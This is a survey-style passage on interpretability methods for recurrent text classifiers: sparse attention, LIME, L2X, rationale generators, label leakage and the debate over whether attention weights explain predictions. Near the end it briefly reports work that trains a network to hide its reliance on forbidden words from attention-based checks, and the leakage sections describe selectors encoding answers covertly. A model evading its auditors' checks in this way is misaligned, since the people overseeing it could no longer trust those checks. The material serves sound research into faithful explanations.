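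Bahdanau and colleagues argue for soft weights with the example of translating "the man" as "l'homme". The choice between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" depends on "man", which a hard link from "the" to "l'" would leave out. In their network, though, the state at "the" already contains information about "man". A hard selector could pick that one state and still translate correctly, but its very clear map would not show that "man" determined the choice of article.

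Sparse attention keeps the gradient and still produces exact zeros. Its best-known form, sparsemax, replaces the softmax with the closest set of weights that are non-negative and sum to 1:

$$\alpha = \underset{p}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \lVert p - e \rVert_2^2$$

For the scores 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5, sparsemax gives weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The third state contributes nothing to the average, so a reader can ignore it with certainty. This is an improvement over softmax, which gives it a weight of 0.12 and leaves the reader to guess whether it matters. But the weights still have no sign. With the polarity scores from before, the first two states contribute 0.07 and −0.6, so the state with the larger weight still matters much less.

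A zero for the third state doesn't exclude the third word, which may have shaped the other two states and their scores. Meister and colleagues found that sparsemax hardly changed the mixing in their bidirectional LSTMs. The spread of influence went from 0.71 to 0.72 on movie reviews and from 0.93 to 0.91 on the treebank. They could not find a small set of influential words behind the small set of selected states. On movie reviews, the agreement between the weights and the gradient scores of words even fell as they made the weights sparser. They suggest that a network trained to select few states may move information into those states. They note that Treviso and Martins (2020) reached the opposite conclusion with a different measure, so the question is still open.

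Sparsity helps more when the weighted vectors are easy to interpret. RETAIN can use sparsemax for its visit weights, and giving a visit zero weight removes all its codes from the sum, although the visit can still influence the weights on other visits.

Researchers are now trying sparse attention on transformers. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares two small transformers that both add two-digit numbers correctly. The ordinary one spreads its attention weights widely. In the sparse one, the first layer links the digits that have to be added, and the second layer uses the carry only when there is one. Each vector entering a transformer's first layer still represents a single digit, unlike an LSTM's states. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the method's main limitation for trained language models is that they need further fine-tuning.

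Rationale generators remove unselected words before the classifier reads the text. With a recurrent classifier, this is the only sure way to keep those words from influencing the prediction.

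## Auxiliary models: local surrogates, trained selectors and rationale generators

A rationale generator works as a pair of networks. One picks words from a text, and the other makes its prediction from those words alone. The network that picks is an auxiliary model, because its purpose is to explain the prediction. Other auxiliary models leave an existing network unchanged and describe its behavior from the outside. People often lump the following four methods together, although they explain different things:

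| Method | What it fits or trains | What it explains | Form of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | A small linear model for each text | An existing network's output near that text | Weights for a few words |
| L2X | One selector for all texts | An existing network's outputs | A fixed number of words or sentences |
| Rationale generator | A selector and a predictor together | The predictions of the new pair | Short phrases |
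| Automaton extraction | One automaton for all sequences | An existing network's behavior as a whole | A diagram of states |

LIME, L2X and rationale generators all work by removing parts of the input. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 such methods, including LIME and L2X. They differ in how they remove an input, which output they examine and how they summarize the effect. The main weakness of trained selectors comes from how they remove words.

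### LIME: a linear model around one text

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier, so it needs nothing from the network except its outputs. It describes each altered copy of a text by a vector $z'$, with a 1 for every word the copy keeps and a 0 for every word it drops. The procedure has four steps:

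1. Choose at random how many words to keep and which ones, and delete the rest.
2. Run the network on the shortened text $z$ and record $f(z)$, its probability for the class under explanation.
3. Weight the copy by its similarity to the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance between texts and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. After perhaps 5,000 copies, choose $K$ words with the lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero. Then fit the coefficients of those words by minimizing

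$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w \cdot z'\big)^2$$

The coefficients $w$ are the attributions.

To see how the linear model handles an interaction, suppose a network's score for "positive" is −0.5 for "not worth", −0.2 for "not" alone, 0.4 for "worth" alone and 0 for an empty text. If all four copies count equally, the best linear fit (with a constant term) gives "not" a weight of −0.55 and "worth" a weight of 0.05. The 0.05 is the average of two effects, a rise of 0.4 when "worth" appears alone and a fall of 0.3 when it follows "not". If $\sigma$ is very small, the empty text hardly counts, and the weights approach −0.9 and −0.3, the scores that occlusion would give. The sign of the weight for "worth" therefore depends on $\sigma$, much as the sign of its score in decomposition depended on the rule for mixed terms.

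Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, keeps the regression but sets the weights of the copies so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values. In the example, the Shapley values are −0.55 and 0.05. They sum to −0.5, the difference between the model's scores for the full phrase and the empty text, so they are complete.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the network is highly nonlinear even close to the text. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the copies and showing the user the result. In the example with equal weights, the fit is off by 0.175 on every copy, a quarter of the interaction between the two words. The weights also vary from run to run because the copies are random. Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against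 overlooking the uncertainty in fitting the linear model.

The 2016 paper's best demonstration of LIME's usefulness involves a non-recurrent classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME revealed a problem that wasn't visible from the accuracy alone. One of the classifier's predictions rested on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

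### L2X: one selector for many texts

LIME starts from scratch for every text. L2X, short for "learning to explain", instead trains a single selector on many texts, after which the selector can explain new ones in one pass. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, ask it to pick the $k$ words that carry the most information about the network's output. If $X_S$ is the selected part of the text and $Y$ is the class the network assigns, the goal is to maximize their mutual information, the amount by which knowing $X_S$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$:

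$$I(X_S; Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(Y \mid X_S)}{P(Y)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(Y \mid X_S)\big] + \text{constant}$$

The constant doesn't depend on the selection, so only the first term matters. The difficulty is that nobody knows $P(Y \mid X_S)$, the probability that the network would assign a class to a text about which one knows only the selected words. L2X therefore trains a second network, the predictor, to estimate it. For any estimate $Q$,

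$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(Y \mid X_S)\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(Y \mid X_S)\big]$$

with equality when $Q$ is correct. This is the variational bound. For instance, if the network calls 90% of the texts with a certain selection negative, an estimate of 90% gives an average of −0.325, and an estimate of 80% gives −0.362. Raising the right-hand side thus improves the predictor and the selector at the same time.

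Choosing a word is a yes-or-no step, which has no useful gradient, and there are more than $10^{19}$ ways to choose 10 words out of 400. L2X gets around both problems with a smooth approximation called the Gumbel-softmax:

1. The selector reads the whole text and gives each word $i$ a probability $p_i$.
2. For each word, draw a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1, and add the noise $G_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$ to $\log p_i$.
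3. Divide the sums by a small constant $\tau$, the temperature, and apply a softmax. Chen and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.1.
4. Repeat the last two steps $k$ times with fresh noise, and keep the largest value that each word receives.
5. Multiply each word's embedding by its value, pass the result to the predictor, and adjust both networks by gradient descent.

Suppose three words have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the noise is 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3. With a temperature of 1, the softmax gives 0.34, 0.63 and 0.03. With a temperature of 0.1, it gives 0.002, 0.998 and almost 0, which is close to choosing only the second word. Over repeated draws of the noise, each word gets the highest value with exactly its probability $p_i$. After training, L2X drops the noise and shows the $k$ words with the highest scores.

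Chen and colleagues tested L2X on the IMDB dataset of 50,000 movie reviews, which average 231 words. They measured post-hoc accuracy by blanking out everything except the selected text, running the original network on what was left, and counting how often its prediction stayed the same. They also asked people to guess the sentiment of 500 reviews from the selected text, and compared the guesses with the network's predictions.

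The word-level experiment explained a convolutional network. When L2X selected ten words per review, the post-hoc accuracy was about 91%, and people's guesses matched the network's prediction in 84.4% of cases. The recurrent experiment used a hierarchical LSTM, in which one LSTM turns each sentence into a vector and a second reads those vectors. When L2X selected a single sentence, the post-hoc accuracy was between 84% and 85%, and people's guesses matched the network's prediction in 77.4% of cases.

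These figures are hard to judge because Chen and colleagues give none for other methods or random selections on the same reviews. Most sentences in a negative review are probably neutral or negative, so even a random sentence might do fairly well. A whole sentence is also a coarse explanation of an LSTM's prediction, because it doesn't show how the first LSTM combined "not" and "worth".

### Rationale generators: a new model that shows its evidence

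Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, train a selector and a predictor together from the start, on the true labels. They call the selector the generator, the predictor the encoder, and the selected words the rationale. The method doesn't use an existing network, so a rationale explains the pair's own prediction and can't explain what an already trained LSTM did.

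The generator is a bidirectional recurrent network that gives every word a probability of selection. A more elaborate version also takes into account which words it has already selected. The encoder, another recurrent network, reads only the selected words. With $z_t = 1$ for a selected word and 0 for any other, the cost of a selection is

$$\lVert \mathrm{enc}(z, x) - y \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

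The squared error makes the rationale sufficient for the prediction, the $\lambda_1$ term keeps it short, and the $\lambda_2$ term favors runs of adjacent words over scattered ones. To train the generator, Lei and colleagues sample a few selections, compute the cost of each, and use

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost} \cdot \nabla \log p(z \mid x)\big]$$

which makes cheap selections more likely and expensive ones less so.

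They tested the method on beer reviews in which each drinker rated a beer's appearance, smell and palate (mouthfeel) separately. For 994 of the reviews, annotators had marked which sentences discussed which aspect. The table gives the share of selected words that fell in sentences marked for the aspect in question. Each method selected about 13% of the text for appearance and 7% for each of the other two aspects.

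| Precision (%) | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model of words and word pairs | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Rationale generator | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

The generator clearly beats attention on all three aspects. But agreement with annotators measures plausibility. Lei and colleagues also made the task easier by training on reviews whose ratings for different aspects were less correlated than usual.

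Reading fewer words can also reduce accuracy. *The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) compared a recurrent network with ordinary attention against two rationale generators. On IMDB, the attention network scored 91.8%, the 2016 design 87.0%, and a later design with a smoother selection step 91.1%. On the Stanford treebank, the scores were 86.2%, 82.0% and 84.1%, respectively. A linear model that ignores word order beat the 2016 design on both datasets.

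L2X and rationale generators look very similar as algorithms. *Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire et al., 2023) shows that both maximize the likelihood of the same kind of probabilistic model. The essential difference is that L2X trains its predictor to reproduce an existing network's outputs, while a rationale generator learns from the labels in the data.

### Automata that imitate the whole network

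A surrogate can also be global, imitating a network on every input. Lei and colleagues mention work from the 1990s that extracted if-then rules and decision trees from trained networks. Murdoch and Szlam's rule lists, built from cell decomposition scores, are a more recent example for LSTMs.

For recurrent networks, the most natural global surrogate is a finite automaton. It has a fixed number of states and a rule that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. A recurrent network works the same way, except that its state is a vector. A classic extraction method, which Omlin and Giles developed in the 1990s, takes advantage of this:

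1. Run the network on many sequences and store its hidden states.
2. Divide the space of hidden states into regions and treat each region as one state of the automaton.
3. For each region and input symbol, record which region the network moves to.
4. Merge states that always lead to the same outcomes.

For a network that reads only the words "not", "good" and "bad", the result might be a diagram with four states: start, negated, positive and negative. Arrows labelled "good" would lead from start to positive and from negated to negative. The diagram shows how "not" and "good" interact without scoring either word.

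The difficult part is deciding how finely to divide the hidden states. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) start instead with a learning algorithm that has the network classify chosen strings and builds the smallest automaton consistent with the results. Their method then compares this automaton with a coarse division of the network's states. If the two classify a string differently, it runs the network on that string and corrects whichever was wrong.

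These methods work best with small alphabets, such as brackets or the symbols of an artificial grammar. An LSTM with a vocabulary of thousands of words can have too many distinguishable states for a readable diagram. Such a surrogate should be judged by how often it agrees with the network, including on inputs the network gets wrong.

### The case for auxiliary models

LIME and L2X need only a network's outputs. They can explain an LSTM, a GRU or a system behind a web interface without any rule for dividing a product between a gate and a signal. Two networks that compute the same function also get the same explanation, apart from random variation, which is what implementation invariance demands. (Automaton extraction usually looks at the hidden states too.)

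A trained selector also takes the data distribution into account. Occlusion and LIME measure how the network's output changes when words are removed, and the resulting texts may be unlike anything in its training data. L2X instead evaluates the selected words by how well they would predict the network's output across the texts that actually occur.

L2X chooses a set of words instead of adding up separate scores, so it can in principle keep two inputs that matter only in combination. Chen and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which the label depended on the product of two numbers, neither informative alone, and L2X was among the best of the methods they compared. The advantage may be fragile, since Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (*Hide&Seek*, 2026) found that L2X picked only 30% of the relevant inputs on a very similar task.

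A trained selector is also faster than LIME, because it needs only a single pass for each explanation, while LIME queries the network thousands of times.

### When the choice of words gives away the answer

The main objection to trained selectors is that their choice of words can reveal the answer even if the words themselves don't. Suppose a selector uses the whole review to determine its sentiment, then picks "the" for positive reviews and "a" for negative ones. The predictor can learn this code and classify reviews accurately from one word each, but that word doesn't show what made the review positive or negative. Training may even favor this outcome, because it rewards accurate predictions from few words regardless of how those words carry the information.

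*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) defines the fault precisely. A selector has no label leakage if

$$p(y \mid x_S,\ \text{the selector chose } S) = p(y \mid x_S)$$

Perhaps half of all reviews that contain "the" are positive, so the right-hand side is 0.5. But all the reviews for which this selector chose "the" are positive, so the left-hand side is 1.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that the joint objective itself causes the problem. If the inputs together fully determine the label, there are at least as many inputs as classes, and each selected input carries a penalty, then the best solution selects at most one input per example and encodes the label in the choice of input.

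They then showed that this happens on images of handwritten digits. They trained L2X to classify each image from a single pixel. They also trained INVASE, a selector that penalizes each selected pixel instead of fixing the number of pixels. To check the selections, they trained a separate network, EVAL-X, on images with random pixels hidden. Random hiding carries no information about the digit, so EVAL-X can't learn a code and has to rely on what the visible pixels show.

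| Accuracy (%) | With its own predictor | With EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to guessing. Almost everything L2X achieved came from where the pixel was. (REAL-X is the remedy that Jethani and colleagues propose.)

The evidence is weaker for text. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, trained a recurrent network to guess a rationale model's decision from the pattern of selected positions alone. For the 2016 design, it was right 69.1% of the time on IMDB and 59.7% on the two-class Stanford treebank, where chance is 50%. They point out that this doesn't prove the predictor used the pattern, because positive and negative reviews might have their telling words in different places. Even for FRESH, which trains its selector and predictor separately,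 the guesses were above chance on all six datasets. The experiment therefore shows that the positions selected in text could serve as a code for the decision, while the digit experiment shows that training can exploit such a code.

In a less obvious form of leakage, the selector hides inputs that determine which other inputs matter. Ellinson and colleagues give the example of a café whose profit depends on hot chocolate sales in cold weather and on iced drink sales in warm weather. A selector can blank out the temperature on warm days only, and the predictor then treats the blank as "warm". The temperature always matters, but if half the days are warm, the explanation leaves it out about half the time. In their artificial data with an even split, INVASE found the deciding input in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%.

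This can happen often in recurrent networks, since one word can open or close the gate for another. For example, a jointly trained selector could leave out the money bag in the reward experiment, because the bag only determined whether later coins counted.

### Ways to remove the code

The simplest remedy is to forbid the most obvious codes. Treviso and Martins trained an explainer to pick words from which a linear model must recover the prediction of an existing recurrent network with attention. They barred the explainer from picking common words such as "the" and, by the end of training, hid the network's prediction from it 80% of the time. These measures rule out codes made from "the" and "a", but not codes made from less common words.

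*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) adds a second predictor that reads only the words left out of the rationale. Training penalizes the generator if this predictor does nearly as well as the main one. If the rationale were just a comma, all the evidence would remain outside it and the penalty would be high. For a review of a beer that "looks pretty gross", the 2016 design selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow" and "no" twice, while the 2019 design selected "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing". The penalty forces the evidence into the rationale, but it doesn't stop the generator from adding a code, such as a meaningless comma, to a rationale that already contains every informative phrase.

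Another approach makes codes easy to copy. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) train one generator to find evidence for "negative" in negative reviews and another to find it in positive reviews, while a third network learns to tell their selections apart. Selecting a comma doesn't help the first generator, because the second can find commas in positive reviews just as easily, but a word like "gross" is harder to match. They prove that this prevents codes, but only when a text is treated as an unordered collection of independent words. The proof therefore doesn't cover codes based on position, such as picking the first word for one class and the last word for the other.

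The most direct solution is to stop the predictor from learning the code. REAL-X trains its predictor on randomly chosen inputs, as EVAL-X does, and trains the selector against that predictor. In artificial data where one input determined which others mattered, REAL-X found that input every time, while L2X found it in 24% to 62% of cases. Two radiologists ranked explanations for 50 chest X-rays and put REAL-X first almost every time. This training makes the predictor's task harder, because it must predict from any possible subset of the inputs.

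Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, apply a similar idea to text. They found that the predictor in the 2016 design sometimes classified rationales accurately but failed on the full reviews they came from, suggesting that it had learned something other than sentiment. In one case, it correctly classified a beer's aroma as negative from a hyphen. They add another predictor, trained on full texts and then frozen, that must also predict the correct label from the rationale, which it cannot do from a hyphen. On two collections of real reviews, this raised the rationales' overlap with human annotations (the F1 score) by up to 8.6% over the best earlier method.

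Other researchers change what replaces the removed inputs. A zero is easy to recognize, so the predictor can see which inputs are missing. Senetaire and colleagues fill the gaps with several random samples from a model of the data. Hide&Seek, the method of Ellinson and colleagues, mixes each input with a random value $\hat{x}_i$ taken from the same column of the data:

$$z_i = m_i\, x_i + (1 - m_i)\, \hat{x}_i$$

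The selector produces the mask values $m_i$, between 0 and 1, and training gradually increases the penalty on their sum. In the tests where INVASE found the deciding input about half the time, the median for Hide&Seek was 100%. With strongly correlated credit-card data as inputs, Hide&Seek beat INVASE and REAL-X on the three tasks with a deciding input, but on one of the simpler tasks its F1 score was 67, against 100 for INVASE.

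Ellinson and colleagues tested Hide&Seek on tables, images and gene data, and it may not transfer easily to text. They argue that codes are hard to learn here because the predictor would have to learn which combinations of values are normal and then detect the odd ones. An odd number in a table may go undetected, but a random word in the middle of a sentence usually stands out, and recurrent networks are good at learning which words belong together.

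An explanation for a time series has to identify which variable mattered at which time, and zero may be a poor replacement for a masked measurement because it can be an ordinary value. Dynamask (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) fits a new mask to each series. Where the mask is near 0, it replaces the measurement with, for example, an average of its neighbors in time. It searches for a mask that keeps few measurements but leaves the network's output nearly unchanged. The network stays fixed, so it can't learn to read the prediction from the pattern of the mask. TimeX++ (2024) trains one explainer for a whole dataset, which is faster for new series but brings back the risk of trivial solutions. It therefore uses a modified training objective and generates altered series that resemble the real data.

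### A selector that decides first

Even a rationale made of sensible words can mislead, because the selector takes the entire text as input before choosing which words to pass to the predictor. Liu and colleagues count it as a unique advantage of rationale generators that words outside the rationale are guaranteed to contribute nothing to the prediction, but this guarantee covers only the predictor. In an example from Jacovi and Goldberg, a reviewer calls a movie about the history of Iran interesting and is "only disappointed" that it is so short. A selector could classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran" and then pass on "disappointed". The predictor would also classify the review as negative, and the rationale would look reasonable without revealing the bias.

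*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) makes the point more generally. A powerful selector can classify a review by any means and then pick the three most positive or most negative words to match its decision. The rationale is then only as interpretable as the selector, which is itself a black box. This is still leakage by the formal definition, because the choice of words reveals the selector's decision. A positive review may contain the word "disappointed", but this selector would pick that word only after deciding that the review was negative.

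L2X's post-hoc accuracy doesn't rule this out either. It does guard against arbitrary codes, such as selecting "the" to signal a positive prediction, because the original network never learned them. But a selector that predicts the network's output and then picks adjectives to match would still score well.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. A predictor first makes a prediction from the full text, a selector then picks words as evidence for it, and the predictor has to reach the same prediction from those words alone. This preserves the predictor's accuracy on full texts and prevents any hidden decision by the selector from affecting the outcome. The check shows that the words are sufficient for the prediction, but doesn't establish that the predictor relied on them. If a review in the planted-token experiments contained both "wonderful" and the token for "positive", "wonderful"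 alone would probably pass the check, even though the network had followed the token.

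## Do attention weights identify the inputs that decided the prediction?

Like rationales, attention weights can mislead by highlighting a word that would justify the prediction when the network relied on something else. In 2019, Jain and Wallace tested whether this happens in recurrent networks and concluded that attention weights largely fail as explanations. Serrano and Smith independently reached a similar conclusion with a different test. Wiegreffe and Pinter then disputed part of Jain and Wallace's argument.

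Jain and Wallace assume that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Critics have challenged both assumptions and the experiments.

### Agreement with gradients and deletion

Jain and Wallace trained bidirectional LSTMs with attention for text classification, question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither). They ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by the size of the gradient, and by how much the output changed when they deleted each word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means that two rankings agree on 70% of word pairs.

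For contrast, they ran the same comparison on an averaging network, which computes each position's vector only from the word at that position. The table gives the average correlation with the attention weights, with a separate value for each class where the two differ.

| Dataset | Gradient, LSTM | Gradient, averaging network | Deletion, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford treebank | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
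| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| AG News | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Anemia (hospital records) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |

The gap between the two networks suggests that the trouble comes from the recurrent states, which mix many words. Part of the gap is built into the gradient test, however, because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed the gradients. In the averaging network, the gradient of the logit for word $t$ is then

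$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t} = \alpha_t\, W \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

so the attention weight is itself a factor in the measure it is supposed to match. In the LSTM, a word affects every state, and the gradient is a sum over all of them:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t} = \sum_s \alpha_s\, W \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}$$

Deleting words avoids this problem, and there too the correlation was about 0.375 higher for the averaging network.

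Another worry is that noise lowers τ, since most words in a review hardly matter and their order in any ranking is close to arbitrary. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but point out that noise should lower the agreement between gradients and deletion just as much. Except on the inference task, those two measures agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by 0.2 or more on average. Jain and Wallace leave open whether attention does well on the few most important words. Wiegreffe and Pinter call this part of Jain and Wallace's work convincing.

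The premise itself is open to question. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients and three related methods, using an LSTM like Jain and Wallace's and DistilBERT, a small transformer. They averaged τ over five datasets:

| Network | Other methods with each other | Attention with other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.43 | 0.18 |
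| DistilBERT | 0.11 | 0.17 |

On DistilBERT, the methods meant to serve as the standard agreed with each other even less than they did with attention. If two rankings differ, at least one must differ from the ideal ranking, but their correlation can't show which. Neely and colleagues also doubt that there is a single ideal ranking. For example, if two words together create a contradiction, neither is clearly more important. They conclude that researchers should stop grading explanations by their agreement with other explanations unless the true ranking is known. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found that explanation methods also disagree on tabular data, and suggests that the disagreement may grow with model complexity.

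This argument weakens the correlation test, but the test still has some value for LSTMs. LIME deletes words and fits a linear model, while integrated gradients uses gradients, yet their scores for the LSTM on IMDB correlated with a τ of 0.65. Attention had a τ of 0.20 with LIME and 0.22 with integrated gradients. When two methods with different weaknesses agree with each other but not with attention, the most likely explanation is that attention measures something else.

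### Shuffling the weights

Jain and Wallace tested their second premise by shuffling the attention weights among the positions of a text, keeping the hidden states fixed, and recomputing the prediction. They did this 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the prediction. The median change in probability was 0.006 for a negative movie review in which "waste" had a high weight. It was also small for many other texts with one very large weight.

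Diabetes was an exception. When a network had detected diabetes in a hospital record, shuffling the attention weights usually changed the prediction a lot. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in such a record are nearly conclusive, so the prediction changes sharply if the network doesn't attend to them.

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, offer a reason why shuffling so often changes little. If the hidden states were all identical, every possible set of weights would give the same average. To measure how close an LSTM comes to this, they use conicity, the average cosine between each state and the mean of all the states:

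$$\text{conicity}(h_1, \dots, h_T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos\!\Big(h_t,\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T} h_s\Big)$$

Conicity was between 0.43 and 0.77 on the 12 datasets. On IMDB it was 0.69, against 0.08 for vectors with random directions. A cosine of 0.69 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so the states are similar but far from identical. For a given class, the effect of the attention weights depends on how much the polarity scores $W_c h_t$ vary, which conicity doesn't measure directly. If the scores all lie between −1.1 and −0.9, for example, so does their weighted average, whatever the weights.

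Mohankumar and colleagues also trained LSTMs with a penalty on conicity. On IMDB, this reduced conicity from 0.69 to 0.08 and accuracy from 89.5% to 88.5%. They report that the new networks' attention weights ranked the states by importance more precisely and agreed better with gradients. On the treebank, though, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 80.0%, about the same as a network without context. The weights there may have become easier to read partly because the LSTM used less context.

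Shuffling the attention weights lowers accuracy over a whole test set. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) reports losses of 1.7 percentage points on the treebank, 5.1 on IMDB and 7.8 on Yelp. So these classifiers do use the weights, even if most individual predictions would be the same without them.

### Searching for different weights with the same result

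Random shuffling can only sample the alternatives. Jain and Wallace therefore also searched for the weights most different from the original ones that left the prediction almost unchanged. For one alternative $\tilde\alpha$, the problem is

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat y(\tilde\alpha) - \hat y(\alpha)| \le \epsilon$$

with the hidden states fixed. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the difference between two sets of weights by comparing each with their average $m$:

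$$\mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) = \tfrac12 \sum_t \tilde\alpha_t \log\frac{\tilde\alpha_t}{m_t} + \tfrac12 \sum_t \alpha_t \log\frac{\alpha_t}{m_t}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of attention weights is 0 when they are identical and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when they put their weight on entirely different positions. In text classification, Jain and Wallace allowed alternative weights to change the predicted probability by at most 0.01. To search by gradient descent, they replaced this strict limit with a heavy penalty (a factor of 500) for exceeding it. They searched for several alternatives at once and rewarded them for differing from each other as well as from the original weights.

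The search often came close to the maximum of 0.69. In the review where the original weights emphasized "waste", it found weights that emphasized "was" instead, and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. The diabetes cases were again harder to manipulate.

Such alternatives are easy to find. In the earlier example, states with weights of 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12 and polarity scores of 0.1, −2 and 1 gave a logit of −0.53. Weights of 0, 0.51 and 0.49 give the same logit, although the state that had the largest weight now has none. The new weights only have to satisfy two equations, one for their sum and one for the logit. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so 177 of its weights are free to vary, as long as no weight becomes negative.

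Wiegreffe and Pinter object that Jain and Wallace's argument treats the attention weights as free parameters. A trained attention layer computes its weights from the hidden states, and Jain and Wallace never showed that any attention layer would produce their alternative weights. They also optimized the alternatives separately for each text, so the weights didn't have to follow a common rule. Jain and Wallace concede that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce them.

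To make the test fairer, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second LSTM to imitate the first one's predictions while using different weights. Its training loss for each text was

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the new network and $b$ the original. For two classes, the first term is the change in probability. The second rewards a difference between the weights, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts. The table shows, for each dataset, their most accurate such network with an average JSD above 0.4.

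| Dataset | F1, original | F1, adversary | Change in probability | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| Stanford treebank | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

A single network that follows one rule for all texts can reach nearly the same predictions with clearly different weights. On IMDB, pushing harder for different weights raised the JSD to 0.615, but F1, which combines precision and recall on the positive class, was still 0.905. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. They also show that the text-by-text search had considerably exaggerated the effect, since it reached larger differences in the weights for the same change in the predictions.

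They trained eight networks from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary without an adversary. On the treebank, the weights were surprisingly stable. On diabetes records without the diagnosis, they varied so much between runs that the large divergences Jain and Wallace found there look less remarkable. A record with no sign of diabetes may contain no decisive word.

Bastings and Filippova describe a method by Pruthi and colleagues (2020) that trains a network to put less attention weight on a chosen set of words, although the network demonstrably still relies on them. A developer who read the attention weights to check whether such a network used forbidden words would wrongly conclude that it didn't. A low attention weight therefore doesn't prove that a network ignores a word, though this result doesn't show that ordinary training produces misleading weights.

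### Must an explanation be the only one?

Wiegreffe and Pinter also object to the premise behind these searches. They claim only that attention provides one possible explanation, so finding a second one doesn't make the first false.

Suppose a review contains both "awful" and "terrible", and the network puts nearly all its attention weight on "awful" and predicts "negative". Moving the weight to "terrible" would leave the prediction unchanged, but the network still used the state at "awful". If the heat map is meant to show what the network computed, the alternative weights are irrelevant.

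The alternative weights matter if the heat map is supposed to show what the prediction depended on. A reader who sees "awful" highlighted may infer that the review would have counted as positive without it, but the alternative weights show that this doesn't follow. The case of "waste" and "was" is harder to defend, because a person would not recognize "was" as a second piece of evidence. The LSTM's state at "was" could support the same prediction only because it already carried information from other words.

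Jain and Wallace disagree with Wiegreffe and Pinter less than the titles of their papers suggest. Jain and Wallace think that when several explanations are available, a network should highlight all of them, but they accept that one sufficient explanation may satisfy some people. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that it is reasonable to demand a unique explanation when trying to understand how the inputs lead to the output. They say their own results should make researchers hesitate before treating attention weights as the one faithful explanation.

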